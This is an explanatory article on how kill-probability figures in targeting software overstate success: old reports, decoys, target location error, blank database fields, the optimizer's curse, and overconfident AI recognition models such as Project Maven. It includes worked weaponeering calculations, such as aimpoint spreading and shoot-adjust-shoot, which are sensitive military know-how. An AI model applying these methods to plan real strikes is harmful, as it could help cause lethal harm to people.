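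Dantas and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They write that the simulation idealises both pilots and leaves out changing weather and worn equipment, and that its simple treatment of the target's response may make it less accurate in other combat scenarios. They say any benefit to pilots is "heavily dependent on model assumptions" and call for further empirical validation, including with data from real training launches. Their code is public, but the data are classified, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the results.

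A single percentage on a display doesn't show this uncertainty. In the hierarchical Bayesian version of Adams and colleagues' kill-chain models, analysts give a range of plausible values for the probability of each step and carry that uncertainty through to the final result. A commander could then see a range instead of just 90%. The range would still be too narrow if the analysts were too sure of their assumptions.

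### How other researchers tested their models

Three other papers test their predictions against different kinds of evidence. *Probabilistic Weapon Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer* (Stagg, Peterson and Weintraub, 2025) uses a network to estimate the probability that an aircraft trying to stay safe is inside a pursuer's engagement zone when the pursuer's position, speed and range are uncertain. *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics* (Li and Castor, 2026) predicts the winners of simulated fights between pairs of aircraft. *Predictive Factor Analysis of Air-to-Air Engagement Outcomes* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2025) uses recordings of South Korean fighter pilots in training.

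| Model | Source of the target's behaviour | Source of the "correct" outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dantas and colleagues | Ranges and distributions set with experts | Missile simulator and lethality model |
| Stagg and colleagues | Assumption that the aircraft holds its heading | Geometric formula, with the pursuer's details drawn at random |
| Li and Castor | Autonomous software agents | Simulated fight |
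| Lee and colleagues | Human pilots in flight | Calculation by the training system |

The network built by Stagg and colleagues came closest to its benchmark, a two-dimensional formula. Over 500,000 test cases, its average error was 0.09 percentage points and its worst was 4.5. A simpler method, a straight-line approximation of the formula, had a worst error of 92 percentage points. Reporting the worst error is useful because an average can hide large errors in individual test cases. But the formula covers only two dimensions, and the test cases came from the same ranges as the training data. Stagg and colleagues warn that the network can do badly in situations far from those it was trained on.

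Li and Castor report that their best model predicted the winner in 91.7% of the simulated fights. Autonomous agents flew both sides in these fights for a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A high score could therefore mean the model had learned the agents' habits, which human pilots may not share.

The South Korean data come closer to real combat because people flew the aircraft. Recording pods on F-16s captured 2,258 simulated missile launches in close-range training between 2009 and 2019. But the training system calculated each shot's kill probability by an undisclosed method, and Lee and colleagues counted any value above zero as a hit. They had to assume that the calculated values reflect real damage, and they describe the data as "partially simulated".

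By this definition, 76.2% of the launches were hits, so a forecaster who always predicted a hit would be right 76.2% of the time. The best model reached 83.0% accuracy. It found nearly all the hits, but its reported accuracy, precision and recall together imply that it also labelled about six in ten misses as hits, so it would give a pilot little warning of a bad shot. One strength is that the version that reached 83.0% used only information a pilot could plausibly obtain about an enemy aircraft in flight.

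Including real pilots in the data may partly explain the lower score. But the projects also differ in missile, range, sample size and the quantity they predict, so the difference between their scores does not measure the effect of human behaviour.

The gunship project accepts lower accuracy than PoKER's network achieves. Torres-Carrasquillo and colleagues report an average R² of 0.81 and a mean absolute error of about four percentage points for each of two munitions, which they call "acceptable for in-flight weaponeering". They mention no comparison with live firings in their abstract. They also apply the four-point figure to "each specific probability prediction", but a single prediction can be off by more than the average.

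### When software acts on the prediction

A learned model may pass its estimate to another program instead of a pilot. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of surrogate models in software that mirrors physical systems, says that a surrogate's value depends on how well it meets the needs of the decision method that uses it. An average error that seems harmless on a display can matter more in an optimiser, which searches through many options for the best one.

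In a small example, Stagg and colleagues asked an optimiser to find the fastest route past a pursuer while keeping the estimated risk at or below 5% throughout. When they recalculated the risk along the network's route by random sampling, it peaked at 5.6%. With a 25% limit, it peaked at 25.6%. The fastest route tends to run right up to the limit, so even a slight underestimate of the risk puts the route over it.

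OptTek's *MDA*, a software vendor's web page, describes a prototype for the US Missile Defense Agency in which models trained on simulated battles predict the kill probability of each pairing of weapon and target. An optimiser then recommends which pairings to use. The demonstration was successful by the vendor's own assessment.

Suppose such a program compares five weapons that each have a true kill probability of 80%. Its predictions are right on average, but each has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. The highest of the five predictions will average about 88%, so a program that always picks the weapon with the highest prediction will overestimate that weapon's kill probability by about eight points on average, even though the model has no overall tendency to overestimate.

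## How old, missing and false inputs change the result

The bomb in the earlier example had a damage width of 15 m and a scatter of 5 m. Its kill probability was 0.90, assuming the aimpoint was exactly on a real launcher. The calculations below show how far that probability falls when the report is old, some launchers are decoys, or the recorded position is wrong. The input values are illustrative and don't describe any particular weapon or war.

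### Old reports

Suppose a drone photographs the launcher 30 minutes before the bomb lands. Assume that launchers stay in one place for 60 minutes on average, and that a launcher is equally likely to leave in the next minute however long it has already been there. The chance that it is still there t minutes after the photograph is then

exp(−t/60)

If the photograph is 30 minutes old, the probability that the launcher is still there is 0.61. The screen still shows a kill probability of 0.90, but the chance of destroying the launcher is 0.90 × 0.61, or about 0.55.

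| Age of the report at impact | Chance the launcher is still there | Chance of a kill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 10 minutes | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 30 minutes | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 60 minutes | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 120 minutes | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The relevant age is the age at impact, which includes the time for planning, approval and flight. The US Air Force wanted to strike mobile targets in less than 10 minutes when General John Jumper was its chief of staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In this example, meeting that goal would keep the chance that a launcher is still in place above 0.84.

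Using average delays can make a strike look more certain than it is. *Calculating the Probability of Successfully Executing the Kill Chain to Analyze Hypersonics* (Rice, 2022) gives each of the five steps from finding a target to engaging it a random duration. In its main example, the steps take an average of 3, 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5 minutes, or 9 minutes in total. But the paper's formula gives only a 57% chance of finishing within 9 minutes, and an 80% chance requires 12.3 minutes. Rice treats the time available as known. If it instead depends on how long a launcher stays in place, with an average stay of 60 minutes and a constant rate of departure, the chance of completing all five steps before the launcher leaves is 86%. If the average stay is 12 minutes, the chance falls to 50%.

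A constant rate of departure is a convenient assumption, but other patterns with the same 60-minute average give different answers. *Study of Engagement with Mobile Targets* (Tassopoulos, 2012) offers a way to estimate whether a target is still present if nobody knows when it stopped. Suppose every launcher stays for exactly 60 minutes and the drone photographs it at a random moment during its stay. The chance that it is still there half an hour later is 0.50. If half of all stays last 10 minutes and the other half 110 minutes, the chance is 0.67, because the drone is more likely to photograph a launcher during a long stay.

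Knowing when the launcher arrived would change these answers again. Thirty minutes after arriving, a launcher that always stays for an hour is certain to still be there, while one from the mixed group has a 50% chance.

The average stay is also uncertain. With a constant departure rate, an average of 30 minutes instead of 60 would cut the chance that the target is still where a 30-minute-old report placed it from 0.61 to 0.37, and an average of 120 minutes would raise it to 0.78. In *How the Timing of Updates on the Location of Strategic Relocatable Targets*, Olynick (1985) simulated a bomber attacking such a target to see how the timing of intelligence updates affected the chance of detecting it. Olynick used only notional numbers, so planners can't use the simulation to estimate how long a real launcher stays in place.

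*Some Weapon System Survival Probability Models* allows the kill probability of each shot to change with time. The probability falls if the target may have moved and rises if the attacker is locating it more accurately. A later strike on a launcher can therefore be more likely to succeed than an earlier one if sensors keep watching the launcher.

Without new observations, the estimated kill probability should fall with every minute of delay, but software may not update it. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes a similar weakness in software that estimates collateral damage. That software is generally static, so staff have to rerun it by hand when new information arrives. The evidence is a 2021 interview with an anonymous employee of a non-governmental organisation, so it doesn't establish how current kill-probability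 tools behave. Records of fixed targets can also go out of date, as one did at Minab in Iran, because a building's use can change.

### Decoys

Armies have long used decoys to draw fire away from real equipment. Take 100 objects that look like launchers, of which 50 are real and 50 are decoys. A detector flags 90% of the real launchers and 60% of the decoys, so it flags 45 launchers and 30 decoys. Only 45 of the 75 flagged objects are real. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

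P(real | flagged) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

The detector flags 90% of real launchers. A planner would be wrong to read that figure as the chance that a flagged object is real, which depends heavily on how many decoys there are. The table shows this for this detector and for a better one that flags only 10% of decoys.

| Share of objects that are decoys | Flagged object is real, if the detector flags 60% of decoys | Flagged object is real, if it flags 10% of decoys |
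|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Suppose testers measure the first detector on images in which 20% of the objects are decoys, and find that 86% of flagged objects are real. The enemy then puts out more decoys, until they make up 80% of the objects in the field. Now only 27% of flagged objects are real, although the detector works exactly as it did in the test. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. The enemy can also build better decoys, so that the detector flags a larger share of them. The ICRC warns that deliberate deception of this kind can quickly make training data obsolete.

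A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first but errs independently, its agreement raises the chance that a flagged object is real from 0.60 to 0.69. If both work from the same image and always agree, the chance stays at 0.60.

The old report and the decoys can affect the same strike. The chance that the flagged object is real, is still there and is destroyed is

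0.60 × 0.61 × 0.90 ≈ 0.33

The screen still shows 0.90.

Checking the site again just before the strike would show whether the object is still there, but it would also change the chance that the object is real, because decoys don't drive away. If all 30 flagged decoys stay in place while only about 27 of the 45 flagged launchers do, an object still there after half an hour has a 0.48 chance of being a launcher, down from 0.60. The chance of destroying a launcher is then 0.43. Software that treated the object's presence and its identity as independent would drop the 0.61 chance that it is still there, keep the 0.60 chance that it is a launcher, and show 0.54.

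### A location error left out of the calculation

Now suppose that the launcher is real and hasn't moved, but that its recorded position is slightly wrong. Weaponeers call the distance between where the target is believed to be and where it is the target location error. Assume that this error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 m in each direction, independent of the bomb's own scatter. Washburn combines independent errors by adding their variances, so the kill probability becomes

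P = 15² / (15² + 5² + 15²) = 225/475 ≈ 0.47

| Standard deviation of target location error, each direction | Kill probability |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.90 |
| 5 m | 0.82 |
| 10 m | 0.64 |
| 15 m | 0.47 |
| 30 m | 0.20 |

*Integrated Fire Support*, a 2004 US study of what ground units would need to use precision weapons well, calls it critical to make the location error of the units' own sensors comparable to the weapon's error. In the table, that is a location error of 5 m, which still lowers the kill probability by eight percentage points.

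A label such as "15 m error" is ambiguous. The kill probability is 0.47 if 15 m is the standard deviation, 0.55 if it is the radius that contains half of all location errors, and 0.57 if every target is exactly 15 m from its recorded position. The damage function also matters. For the cookie-cutter weapon with the same lethal area, the kill probability falls from 0.9999 with no location error to 0.59 with a standard deviation of 15 m.

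The official US method allows for target location error, which Thompson lists among the inputs on delivery accuracy, together with aiming error, ballistic error and the effects of countermeasures. The estimated kill probability is too high when the value entered for target location error is too small, or when software treats a missing value as zero.

For a second round at the same coordinates, the rule for independent rounds gives 1 − 0.53², or 0.72. That is too high, because both rounds share the target location error. To allow for this, suppose the recorded position is a distance r from the target. Each round then has a kill probability of

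p(r) = 0.90 × exp(−r²/500)

where 500 is 2 × (15² + 5²). At a given r the rounds are independent, so the chance that both fail is (1 − p(r))². Averaging over the possible values of r gives 0.34, and the chance of at least one kill is therefore 0.66.

| Rounds at the same aimpoint | Kill probability if independent | Kill probability with shared location error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
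| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.997 | 0.91 |

A planner who knows about the location error but treats the rounds as independent would send four rounds to reach a kill probability of 0.90, when nine are needed.

Aiming the rounds at different points can reduce the problem. Washburn gives an example with four cookie-cutter weapons. If his lengths are in metres, each weapon has a lethal radius of 7.5 m, the shared error has a standard deviation of 7.5 m in each direction, and the separate scatter of each round is 1 m. The best pattern is a square with sides of 11.7 m, which gives a kill probability of 0.80, while aiming all four at the centre gives a little under 0.50. *Explicit Exact Solution of Damage Probability for Multiple Weapons against a Unitary Target* (Wang, Moten and colleagues, 2016) derives an exact solution for a smoother damage function and uses it to find the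 best aimpoints for up to 20 weapons.

The gain from spreading the rounds can also be tiny. For two rounds in the launcher example, the best choice is to aim one about 7 m to each side of the recorded position, which raises the kill probability only from 0.658 to 0.662. Whether the gain is large or small, the planner has to know roughly how large the shared error is, and a planner whose software omits it will see no reason to spread the rounds.

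Watching where the first round lands is more useful. In a procedure Washburn calls shoot-adjust-shoot, an observer reports the miss distance and the crew corrects its aim. If the first round serves only to correct the aim, the second has a kill probability of 0.82, however large the original location error was, compared with 0.66 for two uncorrected rounds. But the observer has to see the target itself, because a round checked only against the wrong coordinates will appear to have landed in the right place. The launcher also has to stay where it is after the first explosion.

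### Blank fields

A blank in a database can mean that somebody looked and found nothing, or that nobody looked. Suppose a database has a field for air defences near each target. 30% of targets have them, and analysts record them in 60% of those cases and leave the field blank otherwise. Out of 100 targets, 82 will have a blank field: 70 without air defences and 12 with unrecorded ones. A target with a blank field therefore has about a 15% chance of being defended. If nobody has searched the area, the chance remains 30%.

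A blank in the database is evidence of absence only to the extent that someone searched and would have found what was there. Software that converts every blank to "none" will overestimate the chance that the weapon arrives. To avoid this, the database needs separate entries for "searched, none found" and "not searched", and a record of how good the search was.

Enemy concealment makes the problem worse because it affects which data are missing. Statisticians describe data as missing at random if, given the recorded data, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Gaps left by chance sensor failures may meet this condition, but gaps left by hiding launcher crews don't, because the crews that are hardest to hit are also the ones that sensors are least likely to record.

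Suppose half of all crews are careful and stay in one place for 20 minutes on average, while the other half are careless and stay for 100. If both groups make the same number of stops, the true average is 60 minutes. But sensors record five stops by careless crews for every one by a careful crew, so the average in the database is 87 minutes. If crews leave at a constant rate, software using that average would give a 30-minute-old report a 0.71 chance of still being right, when the chance for a careful crew is 0.22.

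Collecting more data from the same sensors won't help, because the average will only converge on 87 minutes. Filling gaps with the average of the recorded values has the same problem. The database may still be fairly reliable for launchers that those sensors find in the future, because most of their crews will again be careless. But it is unreliable for a launcher that an informant reports, or for an enemy whose crews have learned to move sooner. Analysts need outside evidence about the stops that the sensors missed, or they have to try a range of assumptions and see how much the result changes.

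### Picking the highest estimate

Choosing the plan with the highest estimate adds another error, as with the five weapons in the earlier missile-defence example. This error grows with the number of options.

Suppose ten plans each have a true kill probability of 0.70, and the estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the top-ranked plan will have an estimate of about 0.85 on average. With 100 plans, the average top estimate rises to about 0.95. Software that writes more plans can therefore produce a higher top estimate without finding a better plan.

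Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and proved that it can occur even when the original estimates are unbiased. Decision-makers who take the estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one should expect the result to fall short of that estimate. Smith and Winkler suggest that these disappointments may be one reason decision-makers become sceptical of formal analysis.

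Their remedy is Bayesian: pull each estimate towards what is typical for plans of its kind. In the simplest version, with a typical value m, the adjusted estimate is

m + w × (estimate − m), where w = v² / (v² + e²)

Here v is the standard deviation of the true kill probabilities and e is that of the estimation errors. If the ten plans are identical, v is zero and every estimate is corrected to 0.70. If the true values vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, w is 0.2 and an estimate of 0.85 becomes 0.73. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions a paper the blogger co-wrote that used a similar Bayesian approach and appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's.

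The adjustment can change which plan ranks first. Suppose the typical value is 0.70 and true values vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. One plan has an estimate of 0.85 but rests on poor data, with an error of 0.15. Another has an estimate of 0.80 and an error of 0.05. The adjustment lowers the first estimate to 0.75 and the second to 0.78. In practice, v and e are hard to find because both require a record of how similar plans turned out.

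Choosing the highest estimate also favours targets with missing data. If one launcher has a recorded location error of 10 m, software will give it a kill probability of 0.64. If a second launcher has a location error of 15 m but the field is blank, software that treats the blank as zero will give it 0.90 instead of 0.47 and rank it first.

### When a rough figure is good enough

An inaccurate estimate can still rank the options correctly, so a planner might accept all of this and still defend the single number.

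The ranking stays correct when the same error overstates every option's kill probability in the same proportion. Suppose two launchers have displayed kill probabilities of 0.90 and 0.70. If both reports are 30 minutes old and both areas have the same share of decoys, the true probabilities are 0.33 and 0.25. Both displayed figures are far too high, but they rank the launchers correctly.

Independent errors distort the ranking less when the options' true values are far apart. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values. A mistake in the simulation made their paper understate the disappointment, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The table below applies the corrected results to kill probabilities whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.10.

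| True kill probabilities of three plans | Chance that the top-ranked plan is the best | Average overestimate for the top-ranked plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 | 42% | 8.4 points |
| 0.56, 0.60, 0.64 | 50% | 7.8 points |
| 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 73% | 5.4 points |
| 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 92% | 2.1 points |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 98% | 0.7 points |

In the first row the ranking is wrong more often than right, but a wrong choice loses at most four percentage points. In the last row a wrong choice loses at least 30 points, but this happens only about 2% of the time. The best argument for rough estimates is that they tend to misrank options only when the choice between them makes little difference.

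The argument fails if an error affects some options much more than others. If the planner is sure that a bunker rated at 0.60 is real, its figure stays the same, because a bunker can't drive away. The launcher's figure falls from 0.90 to 0.33, so the software would rank the worse option first.

An error can reverse the ranking of two weapons even when it is the same for both. Suppose a planner has to choose between a small, accurate bomb and a larger, less accurate one for the same target. The small bomb has a damage width of 10 m and a scatter of 2 m, and the large bomb has a damage width of 20 m and a scatter of 8 m. With perfect coordinates, the kill probability is 0.96 for the small bomb and 0.86 for the large one. With a target location error of 15 m in each direction, these fall to 0.30 and 0.58. The planner therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the location error to rank the weapons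 correctly.

Even when the ranking is correct, the best option may not be good enough. A commander who requires at least a 0.80 chance of success before striking should reject both launchers in the first example, but the display shows one of them at 0.90.

Another reason to accept a rough figure is that the launcher may leave while analysts work on a better one. In the running example, 20 more minutes of analysis without a fresh look at the target reduces the chance that it is still there by 28%. To make up for that, the analysis would have to raise the chance that the object is real from 0.60 to about 0.84. If the only aim is to destroy the launcher, a quick strike may be the better choice. But a bomb on an empty field and a bomb on an occupied house count equally as failures in the kill probability, so it leaves out much of the harm that the extra 20 minutes could prevent.

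## Stated confidence against measured accuracy in AI models

In the decoy example, the 0.60 chance that a flagged object was a real launcher was calculated from the detector's error rates and the share of decoys. A planner in the field seldom knows either, and usually sees the recognition model's own score for its answer instead. On images like those used in testing, that score may be close to how often the model is right, but it can be far too high after a change of sensor, angle or landscape.

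### How a classifier arrives at a percentage

An image classifier works out an internal score for each category on its list. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so the classifier usually converts them with the softmax function. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the categories are launcher, truck and tank, and an image gets scores of 5, 2.5 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 12.2 and 2.7, so the launcher's share of their sum is 148.4/163.3, or 0.91.

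The shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do. But *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) warns that the function does not guarantee calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If all three scores double, the launcher's share rises to 0.99, and if they halve, it falls to 0.70. The launcher has the largest share in every case, because doubling or halving all the scores changes the classifier's stated confidence but not its answers or its accuracy.

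Ordinary training tends to push the scores apart. For each training image, the network usually receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the share it gave the correct category. If that share is about 0.91, the penalty is 0.096, and doubling the scores reduces it to 0.007. A network that classifies every training image correctly can therefore still reduce its penalty by raising its confidence, even though it will make mistakes on new images. Guo and colleagues made this overconfidence widely known in 2017.

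### Measuring the gap

The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort predictions into bins by stated confidence. In each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here is an invented test on 100 images.

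| Average confidence in bin | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.11. A planner who acts only on the highest scores faces the 15-point gap in the top row, so the ECE understates the error for that planner. The ECE also does not distinguish overconfidence, as in the first two rows, from underconfidence, as in the third.

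A detector has to find objects as well as name them, so its measured accuracy also depends on what counts as correct. A common rule compares the box the detector draws with the true box, and requires the area they share to be at least half of the area they cover together. If a person fills a box of 10 by 10 pixels, a predicted box of the same size passes when it is 3 pixels to one side, with a ratio of 0.54, but fails at 4 pixels, with 0.43. The same 4-pixel error on a vehicle 100 pixels across gives a ratio of 0.92. A detector of small objects can therefore look badly overconfident under one rule and reasonably calibrated under a more lenient one.

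*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on detecting people in infrared drone images, separates this effect from that of choosing whether to average over detections or over images. Suppose one image contains a single detection, which is correct, and another contains nine, of which three are correct, and all ten have a confidence of 0.9. Over the ten detections, accuracy is 0.40, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.50. Calculating the gap for each image and averaging the two gives 0.33. A detector's published calibration error therefore means little unless both choices are reported with it.

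### A change of sensor and angle

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor used to find several missiles from almost directly above. On the second sensor's data, it was right about 25% of the time, but its stated confidence was about 90%. Simpson found the confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data.

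The test is known only from this talk, and no data are public, so outsiders cannot tell how many images it used, how the testers counted a correct answer, or whether the 90% confidence figure was an average. If it was an average over the same outputs that were 25% correct, the ECE was at least 0.65, because the ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy. A planner who multiplied a weapon-effect figure of 0.90 by a recognition score of 0.90 would expect a strike to succeed 81% of the time. If recognition were correct only 25% of the time, the expected success rate would be about 23%.

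The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear which change caused the poor result. Shaya (2026) varied such conditions separately in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, using synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which can be taken at night and through cloud.

For more than 25 years, researchers in this field have measured progress on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Networks now score about 99% on it. Shaya trained a network on the images with the middle blanked out, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around the missing vehicle. It still identified the vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Each type of vehicle stood on ground that looked much the same in the training and test images, so the network could use the ground to identify the vehicle. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced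 a larger radar benchmark with 40 types of civilian vehicle, had already cautioned that results under MSTAR's ideal conditions cannot show that the recognition problem is solved.

On the newer benchmark, Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them in a factory area, a city and woodland.

| What the network received | Accuracy on held-out images from the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
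|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing the background raised the network's accuracy on the new scenes by eight percentage points, so the background had been causing some of its errors. Even when the images showed only the vehicle, the network was wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

Shaya then varied the depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down, while keeping the number of training images fixed. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. The last figure is close to Simpson's 25% only by coincidence, since the sensors, objects and number of categories differed. Accuracy depended on having training images taken close to the angle of use. Spreading the same number of images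 over more angles did not help. With a 15° gap, accuracy was 57.9% after training at one angle and 56.3% after training at three.

Such images can be hard to get. A company developing driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians from more angles, but the Air Force cannot do the same with Russian or Chinese missiles. Researchers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones.

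Shaya's results are accuracies, so they don't show whether the network's stated confidence also fell to 23% on the new scenes. If it did, users could at least see from the low confidence that the identifications were unreliable. Studies that measure confidence suggest that it usually does not fall far enough. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly holds up. It also cites later work by Guillory and colleagues, who tried to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its confidence scores. They found that these estimates also degrade under shift, which makes the scores least informative when nobody has had time to label new images and check the model's accuracy directly.

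AI models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detectors in unfamiliar conditions, describes both high scores for wrong detections and low scores for correct ones. The mismatch can vary with the type of object, its size and its position in the image, so a planner cannot correct for it by simply taking 20 points off every score.

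Wiles and colleagues, also cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found that larger models and larger training collections tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar data. The radar results are less encouraging. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, it scored four to six points higher than the network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, so it relied more on the background. On whole images from new scenes, it scored only 16.8%. Both models did very poorly on the new scenes, and Shaya puts little weight on which did better because the official benchmark results rank them in the opposite order.

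### Maven's accuracy

The best-known figures for an American system in use come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Military Times' account of that report, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are out of date because the models have since changed. They also don't measure calibration, which depends on how confident the models were in those answers.

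"Identified correctly" is ambiguous too. As with the detector in the decoy example, it could mean the share of real tanks that the software found or the share of its "tank" labels that were right. The second measure matters more for a strike.

Newer information comes mainly from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of Project Maven in 2026. The U.S. military sent the first models to Somalia in 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that more than half of their detections were wrong. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the marks on detected objects also flickered because the software assessed each video frame separately. The analysts soon stopped using the software.

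Combining frames can remove the flicker but create a new source of overconfidence. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be a launcher or a truck before anyone looks, and each of ten frames on its own would justify a 60% probability that it is a launcher. Software that treated the frames as independent would multiply together the 1.5-to-1 odds from all ten and show 98%. But ten frames taken within a second from the same angle are almost the same picture, so the probability should stay close to 60%.

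Maven's later difficulties resemble Shaya's results. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson said that models which had become good enough in deserts dropped to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, they failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores recovered after the team collected new satellite images and the suppliers retrained the models, but that took time. A force relying on such models in the first days of a war would have to fight before retraining was finished, unless it had collected the right images beforehand.

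The Maven team has been doing this for Chinese ships since 2023 and has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson nevertheless described many problems and said accuracy was lower than anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data. She gave no percentage for ships. On a vessel with one camera, a drop of sea spray can interfere with tracking.

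Manson also said that the project struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human analysts. That is a reason for caution about the 84%, which may come from a later test or a narrower task. Supporters of the project also objected to the comparison, arguing that the models could search areas far too large for any human team and pass what they found to people to check, so the models might find more targets even with a lower hit rate per object.

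Official statements are more favourable but less specific. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has run Maven's work on imagery since 2023, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Its director told Defense One (2025) that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80%, partly because of better models. A shorter delay makes it more likely that a launcher is still in place, but not that the detection is correct. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, the agency has also drawn up formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one from Maven.

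Pierson gives the most confident view in *Sensing the Threat* (2026). Pierson, a former director of analysis at the NGA, considers computer vision mature and blames institutions for adopting it too slowly. That claim covers spotting changes across wide areas and tracking known objects, so it could be true even if models identify objects poorly. Pierson writes that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, while a strike may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Making that distinction takes detailed labels, which go out of date as an enemy modifies its equipment. Pierson also finds little doctrine for handling confidence scores, so analysts would still need guidance on how to use even a well-measured score.

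### Decoys and unfamiliar objects

A classifier divides 100% among the categories it knows, so its result can look confident even when the object matches none of them well. If the list contains only launchers, trucks and tanks, the classifier must divide the 100% among those three even for an inflatable launcher or a school bus. Suppose an unfamiliar object matches all three weakly, with scores of 1 for launcher, −2 for truck and −3 for tank. The softmax function, which converts scores into shares, gives launcher 0.94. An object with higher scores of 5, 2 and 1 also gets 0.94 for launcher, because softmax uses only the differences between scores.

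Shaya found something similar when the reference images were incomplete. In one experiment, most vehicle types had training images at the test angle and a few did not. When the nearest training images of those few were 45° away, the network recognised them only 9.0% of the time and assigned most of their images to types it had been trained on at the test angle. It recognised them 22.4% of the time when no type had training images at that angle. An army that improves its image library for most vehicles can therefore make recognition worse for the others, which may well be the newest or rarest.

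Battle damage and camouflage also change what a sensor records. Manson described how Maven's models in Ukraine could not distinguish intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets, so they would have been useless for judging whether a strike had worked. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. That is one manufacturer's estimate, and it concerns missed targets, whereas decoys cause systems to detect targets that aren't real.

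An enemy can deceive even a well-calibrated model, because calibration is an average over the images the testers chose. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to each of 1,000 test images and is right about 950 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated on that test. If an enemy learns what the other 50 images have in common and makes its decoys look the same, the model will still assign each decoy a confidence of 0.95 and be wrong every time. Simpson, too, regarded the Air Force test as a reminder of how vulnerable recognition software is to false data.

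### Language models

According to Military Times, Anthropic's Claude answers users' questions in the Maven Smart System, helps rank targets by strategic importance, and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Language models may also take on target recognition. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) adapts one to answer questions about the MSTAR radar images. Shaya's network could identify most of the vehicles in those images from the ground around them, so a correct answer on that benchmark does not prove that a model relied on the vehicle itself.

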